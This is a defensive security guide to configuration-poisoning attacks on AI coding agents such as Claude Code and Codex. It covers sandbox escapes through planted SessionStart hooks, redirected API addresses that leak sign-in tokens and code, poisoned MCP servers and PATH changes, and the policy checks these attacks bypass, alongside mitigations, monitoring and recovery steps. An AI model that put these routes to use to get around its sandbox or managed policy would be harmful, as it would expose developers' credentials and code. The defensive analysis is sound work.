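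The sandbox runtime needs careful configuration. The developer must let Claude Code write to the project folder, `~/.claude` and `~/.claude.json`, which hold the settings an attacker would want to change. The runtime automatically blocks writes to `.mcp.json`, Git's hooks and settings, and the shell's startup files at the top of the project. Other configuration paths stay writable, and Anthropic tells users to add rules for them because a session could plant a hook or MCP server there. If the developer later started Claude Code without the runtime, the planted program would run with her full access.

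### Why settings files need write protection

Claude Code had a flaw of this kind before version 2.1.2, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*. On Linux, the sandbox let commands write to the project's `.claude` folder but made `settings.local.json` inside it read-only. It didn't protect `settings.json` if that file was missing when the session started, so malicious code in the sandbox could create it.

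The new file could contain a `SessionStart` hook. The sandbox confined the code that wrote the hook, but Claude Code ran the hook outside the sandbox the next time it started. An attacker who could run a command inside the sandbox, for instance through a malicious package's install script, could therefore gain the developer's full access when she restarted the agent. Folder trust would not have prevented this if she had already trusted the project.

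MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* says Claude Code 2.1.2 fixed the flaw but doesn't explain how. On Linux, current versions create an empty, read-only placeholder wherever a protected settings file is missing, so a sandboxed command can't create the file. They remove the placeholder after the command finishes. An assessment in the MITRE record, dated 6 February 2026, lists no known exploitation.

Cursor's `.cursor/mcp.json` flaw in 2025 also involved a file that didn't exist yet. Protecting a settings file means protecting its path even before the file exists. OpenAI says Codex makes a project's `.codex` folder read-only "when it exists as a directory", which leaves open what happens in a project without one. Testing a current version would settle that.

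Claude Code now protects many more paths than the one in the advisory. Sandboxed commands can't write to Claude Code's settings files in the working folder or any folder above it, or to most of `~/.claude`. They also can't change the project's `.vscode` folder, the file that lists its MCP servers, or the folders that hold skills, hooks and custom commands. Adding one of these paths to the list of writable folders doesn't remove the protection. Only turning off all file restrictions does.

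This protection sometimes interferes with ordinary work. A `git checkout` that needs to replace a protected file fails, and Claude may then offer to run the command outside the sandbox. If a session is killed before it cleans up, the empty placeholders remain and block later changes to the settings.

The agents differ in how much they protect Git's own data, where the GitSpawn attacks placed their commands. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only. Claude Code protects Git's hooks and configuration but leaves the rest writable, so the agent can still commit. Copilot's command-line program gives sandboxed commands read and write access to the whole folder by default.

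Protecting known settings files does not cover every risk, because tools outside a sandbox may later act on other files written inside it.

### Credentials inside the boundary

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the entire disk, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic provides no ready-made list of credentials to hide, so users have to name each file or environment variable and choose whether to block or mask it. A command that reads a masked credential gets a placeholder, and the sandbox's proxy substitutes the real value in requests to approved servers. On macOS, Claude Code blocks credential files instead of masking them.

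A project file can configure Claude Code to hide a credential but can't set up masking, because the masking settings determine where the proxy may send the real value. If a repository could set that destination, an attacker could use masking to send the credential to their own server.

Copilot's command-line program automatically masks the credentials for Git and for GitHub's command-line tool. For Git, the proxy supplies the real credential only to the original server and repository path. But the sandbox lets commands read the configuration of developer tools, including tokens for package registries, so that installations work. If outbound connections are allowed, malicious code could read such a token and send it elsewhere. Users can turn off access to this configuration or restrict which servers commands can contact. Microsoft advises users to review which of these credentials a sandboxed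 process can use.

In Codex's cloud service, a setup stage installs the project's dependencies and can use any secrets the customer has configured. The service removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent has no internet access unless the customer enables it. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine, and a proxy issues more limited credentials for use inside. In both designs, a poisoned hook that runs during the agent's session would have access to fewer credentials than on a developer's laptop.

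### What a devcontainer lets the project decide

A devcontainer's configuration file, `devcontainer.json`, can define an `initializeCommand`, which the editor runs on the host before it creates the container and again on later starts. Other setup commands, such as `postCreateCommand`, run inside the container. A developer who opens a stranger's project in a devcontainer to protect her machine may therefore run the stranger's command on that machine first.

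Visual Studio Code asks a developer to trust a local folder before it reopens the folder in a container. At that point, the developer's protection is the trust prompt and their reading of `devcontainer.json`. Microsoft recommends checking a project's tasks, hooks and MCP commands in Restricted Mode before trusting it, and `initializeCommand` deserves the same check.

The editor normally shares only the project with the container, but `devcontainer.json` can also mount the developer's home folder. If that folder is writable, a malicious program in the container could read her SSH keys, edit her shell's startup file or add a hook to `~/.claude/settings.json`. Either edit would take effect on the host the next time she started a terminal or Claude Code there.

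Mounting Docker's socket is just as dangerous and looks less suspicious. Programs send instructions to Docker through this file, and some projects mount it so that their tests can start other containers. A program with access to it can tell Docker to start a container with any of the host's folders mounted. Anthropic warns in its sandbox guide that allowing this socket effectively grants access to the host system.

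OpenAI's example devcontainer stores Codex's configuration in a persistent mount, so users keep their settings when they rebuild the container. Rebuilding would remove malicious software installed elsewhere in the container, but if an attacker had added a poisoned MCP server to those settings, Codex would start it again.

Even without a mounted home folder, the container may have access to the developer's accounts. Visual Studio Code's extension for devcontainers copies her Git configuration and lets Git inside the container request passwords from the host. If she is running an SSH agent, which holds her private keys and answers login requests, the extension also gives the container access to it. The keys stay on the host, but a program in the container can use the SSH agent to log in and push code under her name. This access ends when the connection closes, whereas a copied key would keep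 working.

The project can also set environment variables inside the container. If it set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, Claude Code would inherit the address from the environment instead of reading it from the project configuration, so folder trust would not block it. An address in the developer's user configuration would override the variable, but a newly built container may not have that configuration.

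A project's definition can also copy a named environment variable from the host into the container. Developers use this to pass in a token that their tests need. A malicious definition could name a variable that commonly holds a cloud credential, and the container would receive the credential if the developer had set that variable on her machine.

All of these options are useful in a project that the developer's own team maintains. For unfamiliar code, it would be safer to use a definition that she or her company wrote instead of the one in the project's `.devcontainer` folder. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish example definitions that include a firewall. The agent also shouldn't be able to rewrite the definition while it works, so the sample permission profile in OpenAI's documentation makes the `.devcontainer` folder read-only.

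### A redirected API address in a well-built container

Suppose a developer wants Claude Code to explain a repository she has just cloned. She uses her own container definition, which mounts only that project, with write access so that the agent can edit it. It doesn't mount the Docker socket or her home folder, and she has turned off Git and SSH credential forwarding. She signs in to Claude Code inside the container, where programs can reach any website.

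The repository's `.claude/settings.json` sets `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to an attacker's server. The developer accepts the trust dialog, partly because she expects the container to protect her, and asks her question. Claude Code then sends her question, the relevant source code and her sign-in token to the attacker's server. Nothing in the container changes which server Claude Code uses. Backslash Security's tests showed the same redirection.

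Her SSH keys, browser data and other projects aren't in the container, so the attacker can't read them, even if he adds a shell command to the model's answer and Claude Code runs it. On an unprotected laptop, the same command could have read everything in her account, so the container has prevented much of the possible damage.

Her sign-in token is different because Claude Code has to send it in order to work. Once the attacker has a copy, he can use it with Anthropic's real API, as Forever Security did. He can do this from his own computer, where her container has no effect.

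The attacker can also read the project's code. Claude Code includes parts of it in its requests, and he can use tool calls to request the rest. He can alter files too, because the agent needs write access to do its job. If the developer later commits an altered file, the change leaves the container with her other work.

A virtual machine would give the same result. Its boundary is stronger, but the attacker doesn't have to break through it, because the agent sends the credential and code to the attacker over a connection that the boundary permits. Allowing outgoing traffic only to Anthropic's servers would block this particular redirection.

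OpenAI similarly warns that if Codex runs in a devcontainer without its own sandbox or approval prompts, a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. It advises running Codex this way only with trusted repositories. This advice rules out a common reason for using a container, which is to let an agent work freely on untrusted code.

Deleting the container after she discovers the redirection removes any program the attacker left running there, but it doesn't cancel the stolen token, which she has to revoke with Anthropic. The project folder also remains on her machine, including the poisoned settings file and any changes the attacker made to the code. If she trusts that folder and starts Claude Code there outside the container, it will read the same address again.

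## Managed settings, narrower credentials and monitoring

A repository can redirect Claude Code's requests because project settings override the developer's own. Managed settings override both, so a company that sets `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` there controls where its developers' requests go, whichever repository they open. Managed settings can also restrict hooks, MCP servers and permission modes. These controls work only while the managed settings are installed on the developer's machine.

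### How a policy reaches the machine

Anthropic's *Managed settings* lists four sources of policy, which Claude Code checks in order. They are Anthropic's servers or a customer's own gateway, device-management software, a `managed-settings.json` file in a system folder, and, on Windows, the user's part of the registry. By default, Claude Code uses the first source that contains a policy and ignores most of what the others say. If a company has a careful policy file on every laptop, Claude Code could therefore ignore much of it once somebody adds one setting in the web console. The `/status` command shows which source is in use and which ones Claude Code skipped.

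Device-management policies are the hardest to remove. According to Anthropic's *Admin setup*, changing them requires administrator rights, while any program running as the developer can write to the user's part of the registry. Many developers are administrators on their own machines, and malware that gains those rights can change the policies.

Delivering settings from a server requires no device management, but Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls it "a client-side control, not a security boundary". If the developer's shell exports a non-default `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, Claude Code doesn't fetch the policy. One line in a shell startup file can therefore redirect the traffic and prevent Claude Code from fetching the policy that would have corrected the redirect. The `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting makes Claude Code exit when a fetch fails, but it doesn't help here because a session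 that skips the fetch starts without waiting. A policy stored on the device still applies.

An automated build also misses a server-delivered policy if it uses an API key from Anthropic's developer console, because the key belongs to a separate organisation from the Claude account where the company set the policy. The company can put a managed settings file on the build machine or give the build a token from the Claude account's organisation.

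### Fixing the API address

Since Claude Code version 2.1.285, an administrator can supplement a managed address with `allowedProviders`, which lists the services a machine may use to reach Claude. If the company uses Anthropic directly and leaves custom addresses off the list, Claude Code refuses any session that points elsewhere. If the company uses a gateway, Claude Code continues only if the session's address matches the managed one. It repeats the check when the session next contacts the API, so switching to an unlisted provider mid-session also fails.

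The list doesn't cover the route that requests take. `HTTPS_PROXY` can send them through an intermediate server, and other variables determine which certificates Claude Code accepts. An attacker who changed both kinds of variable could read even requests addressed to the correct server. Anthropic tells administrators to set these variables in managed settings too.

Codex gives administrators less control over the API address. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as of June 2026, distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. It lists approvals, the sandbox, hooks and MCP servers among the security-sensitive settings that requirements can control, but it doesn't list the API address. An administrator could set the address as a managed default, which Codex reapplies each time it starts. But on Windows, the file for managed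 defaults is in the user's home directory, where malware can edit it.

### Approved hooks, approved servers and forbidden modes

In Claude Code, `allowManagedHooksOnly` blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins. Hooks still run if they come from the administrator, from plugins the administrator has forced on, or from an application that embeds Claude Code. Codex has an equivalent, `allow_managed_hooks_only`. Either setting would have stopped a committed `SessionStart` hook like Miasma's.

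Managed hooks can also check what the agent does. *AI Coding Assistants Are Unpredictable. GitGuardian AI Hooks Give You Control* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a product from the security company GitGuardian whose hooks scan prompts, commands, file reads and MCP calls for exposed credentials. Such hooks have nothing to scan when a poisoned `PATH` or MCP server starts a program without a tool call.

Claude Code has an allowlist for MCP servers, `allowedMcpServers`, and a second setting, `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, that makes it ignore entries developers add to the list. Even with this setting on, if no administrator has supplied an allowlist, every server loads unless a separate denylist blocks it. The example in Anthropic's guide identifies a server by name, and such an entry would still match after an attacker replaced the server's command.

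Codex checks both the server's name and its command or web address. The developer who added this check, gt-oai, acknowledges that if someone replaces the program at an approved path, Codex will still start the replacement. This note is preserved in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/cli*, a copy of the Codex source code. Recording a hash of the program would detect the replacement but would also make the check fail after every legitimate update. If an administrator approves a command as broad as `npx`, which downloads and runs npm packages, the check may also accept any package.

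Administrators can forbid the riskiest modes in both Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code's managed settings can disable the mode that bypasses permission prompts. In Codex, the administrator lists the permitted approval policies and sandbox modes. Codex replaces any other value with a permitted one, even if it was set on the command line. These requirements should have forced the unprotected second copy of Codex in Forever Security's test back into a permitted mode.

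When its requirements come from OpenAI's servers, though, Codex runs without them if it has no valid stored copy and the download fails. A `requirements.toml` file in a system folder doesn't depend on that download.

### What a project can still change

Claude Code combines lists from different settings files, so a project can add its own entries to a managed list of permitted commands or domains. To prevent this, an administrator must set a separate lock for each list. The lock for permission rules also discards the rules that developers wrote to block commands, so an administrator who relies on any of these rules must copy them into the managed settings.

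The restriction on hooks doesn't cover every setting that can run a command. A project can still name an `apiKeyHelper` script or a command that refreshes Amazon credentials, unless the managed settings define those.

A trusted project can also change `PATH`. A managed value should override the project's, but developers install their tools in different folders, so a single company-wide value might not work on some machines. An example in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* sets a fixed `PATH` for the commands Codex runs. Codex can also withhold environment variables whose names suggest a key, secret or token.

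In Visual Studio Code, a trusted project can change its own MCP servers without a new approval, according to Microsoft's documentation.

### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

A credential that expires quickly limits how long a thief can use it. Claude Code can run an `apiKeyHelper` script that fetches a short-lived token from a company's password vault. By default it reruns the script every five minutes, but the service that issues the token sets how long it remains valid. Credentials from such a script don't cause Claude Code to fetch server-managed settings, so a company that uses this kind of script should deliver its policy through the device.

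A short token lifetime helps less when the attacker can read the developer's files. As Kramer points out, the files that store an agent's sign-in may also hold a refresh token, which can extend access after the original token expires. A redirected request normally carries only the access token, so an attacker who controls just the API address would lose access when that token expires, unless the poisoned address stays in place and Claude Code sends him each new token.

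Automated work should have its own credential, so that a poisoned build exposes only what the build needs and the company can revoke the credential without interrupting anyone. The `claude setup-token` command creates one for Claude Code, and Backslash Security found that Anthropic's server blocked this kind of token from accessing an account's API keys. For running Codex in shared build systems, OpenAI recommends API keys, which don't give access to cloud features such as code review on GitHub.

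These limits still apply to a stolen token because the server enforces them, checking the token's expiry date and permissions on every request. A managed setting can require developers to sign in to a particular organisation, but a thief who has copied a token can use it from a different program that never reads the setting.

### Lists of permitted servers

If a company's network lets the agent contact only approved servers, a redirected request never reaches the attacker. This restriction has to cover the agent itself. In Claude Code, an administrator can lock the sandbox's list of permitted domains with `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, but model requests, hooks and local MCP servers bypass the sandbox. Controlling them requires a company firewall or a restricted container network.

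A domain list is still more reliable than blocking particular commands. Anthropic warns that a rule against `curl`, a common download program, doesn't match the program when it's called by its full path. Blocking Claude's own web-fetching tool leaves `curl` available.

The main weakness of a domain list is that an attacker may collect stolen data on a permitted server. Anthropic's example of a locked list allows GitHub and npm, which most developers need. Miasma posted its stolen credentials to public GitHub repositories, so a list that allowed GitHub would probably have let them through. Because the list filters by host and not by account, it can't block malware from uploading passwords to GitHub without also blocking developers from pushing code there.

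Telling whether an upload is going to the company's repositories or someone else's requires reading the encrypted request. Claude Code can send sandboxed traffic to a company's own inspecting proxy, which could block uploads to any other repositories. The proxy then handles everyone's credentials and source code, so it becomes a valuable target. Traffic to model providers presents the same difficulty, because an attacker can open an account with Anthropic and have malware upload files to it. For this case, Anthropic offers tenant restrictions, which limit the Anthropic organisations that people on a company's network can use.

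### What monitoring can detect

**Recorded hashes.** A monitor can store a hash of every settings file and report any that change. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes a scanner built to protect an agent that runs unattended with real credentials. The scanner recorded hashes for 116 instruction and hook files in 43 repositories. Each day it checks new or changed files for warning signs such as unusual size, long encoded text, commands that download and run a script, and phrases typical of prompt injection. It can also check a repository before an agent reads it.

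The team wrote ten malicious files to test the scanner, and it caught all ten. It also flagged three of the 116 real files, or 2.6%, all of them the team's own security hooks. The test is too small to generalise from, because a scanner that missed a quarter of attacks would still catch all ten files about 6% of the time. The same team wrote both the checks and the test files, whereas an attacker would try to avoid the checks. Workloft acknowledges that the scanner could miss a plainly worded instruction and would accept a file that was already poisoned when it recorded the first hashes.

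Workloft's scanner might also miss a changed API address. The file's hash would change, but an ordinary web address doesn't match any of the scanner's warning signs. A monitor should therefore report every change to an address, hook, server command or `PATH`, whether or not the new value looks suspicious. In `~/.claude.json`, it needs to compare individual values, because Claude Code keeps caches and project records there and a hash of the whole file would change during normal use.

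Security teams can use the ready-made queries in Kramer's toolkit to find agents' settings and credential files and monitor access to them. Claude Code can also run a `ConfigChange` hook when a settings file changes. This is useful for logging, but the hook may miss edits made while no session is open.

The operating system can record each program that the agent starts, and both Claude Code and Codex can export records of their own activity. A program with no matching tool call in the agent's records must have started some other way, sometimes before the first prompt, for example through a hook, an MCP server or a background call to Git. Most such programs are legitimate, so a security team first needs a list of what normally starts in each project. The team can then spot an unfamiliar script or a copy of `git` running from inside a repository.

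These records have gaps. Security software on Windows can't monitor programs running inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, where many developers run their agents, unless the company installs a separate monitor there. *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, warns that OpenAI's compliance records don't cover Codex on a developer's own machine, and that users can change the managed defaults for activity logs during a session. It suggests using a required hook instead.

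A company that knows which servers its agents should contact can check for changed addresses by looking for connections to any other servers. It can also collect the output of `claude doctor`, which reports when a custom address has made Claude Code skip the policy fetch. Either signal can arrive after the first request has exposed a credential, so monitoring mainly limits how long the theft lasts.

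### Recovering from a poisoned setting

Revoking a stolen credential is safe at any time, so defenders should do it immediately, from another machine if possible. They should issue the replacement only after cleaning the settings, because the agent sends its new credential wherever the settings direct it. Mitiga demonstrated this with a hook that restored the attacker's address at the start of every session.

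1. Close every agent session, and save copies of the settings files as evidence.
2. Remove whatever could write the poisoned setting again, such as a hook, an installed package or a line in the shell's startup file.
3. Correct the setting everywhere it appears, including the project, the user configuration and the shell. Check the list of trusted folders too.
4. Open a new terminal, start the agent in an empty folder without signing in, and confirm the address and the settings in use.
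5. Sign in again and replace every other credential that the poisoned program could have read.
6. Remove the setting from the shared repository and its other branches, and tell everyone who pulled it.

If malware ran under the developer's account, cleaning the agent's settings isn't enough, and rebuilding the machine is safer than searching for everything the malware changed.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps the five most recent backups of `~/.claude.json`. They can help show what changed, but Claude Code saves a backup before each write to the file, so all five may date from after the attack. The developer should check the MCP addresses and trusted folders in a backup before restoring it.

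### Five cases against each defence

The table assumes a current version of Claude Code with a device-level policy, including the locks on hooks and MCP servers. Isolation means running the whole agent in a container that mounts only the project, and a company firewall enforces the rules on outgoing traffic. In the first four cases, a malicious commit changes a project that the developer already trusts. In the fifth, malware running under the developer's account rewrites the user configuration. "Limits" means the attack can still succeed but does less damage, or someone has a chance to stop it.

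| Defence | Redirected address | Project hook | Changed MCP server | Altered search path | Rewritten user configuration |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Managed settings | Prevents: the managed address overrides the project's | Prevents: project hooks don't run | Limits: can block an unapproved server, but not new code at an approved path | Misses: the locks don't cover `PATH`, unless the policy sets it | Limits: overrides the address and blocks hooks, but the malware keeps running |
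| Approval tied to content | Limits: shows the new address, but she may accept it | Limits: shows the new hook, but she may accept it | Limits: shows the new command, but she may accept it | Limits: works only if the check includes variables | Misses: malware can edit the saved approvals |
| Isolation | Limits: protects other files, but not the token or project code | Limits: the hook reaches only what is in the container | Limits: the server reaches only what is in the container | Limits: the false program runs in the container | Misses: the malware runs outside the container |
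| Narrower credentials | Limits: the stolen token expires and permits less | Limits: the hook finds less worth stealing | Limits: the server finds less worth stealing | Limits: the false program finds less worth stealing | Limits: old tokens expire, but malware can take new ones |
| Outgoing traffic rules | Prevents: the firewall blocks an unlisted server | Limits: the hook can use a permitted host | Limits: the server can use a permitted host | Limits: the false program can use a permitted host | Limits: the malware can use a permitted host |
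| Monitoring | Limits: reveals the new address, perhaps after the first request | Limits: reveals the program after it starts | Limits: reveals the new command, but not always new code behind it | Limits: reveals `git` running from the project folder | Limits: reveals the edit, unless the malware disables the monitor |
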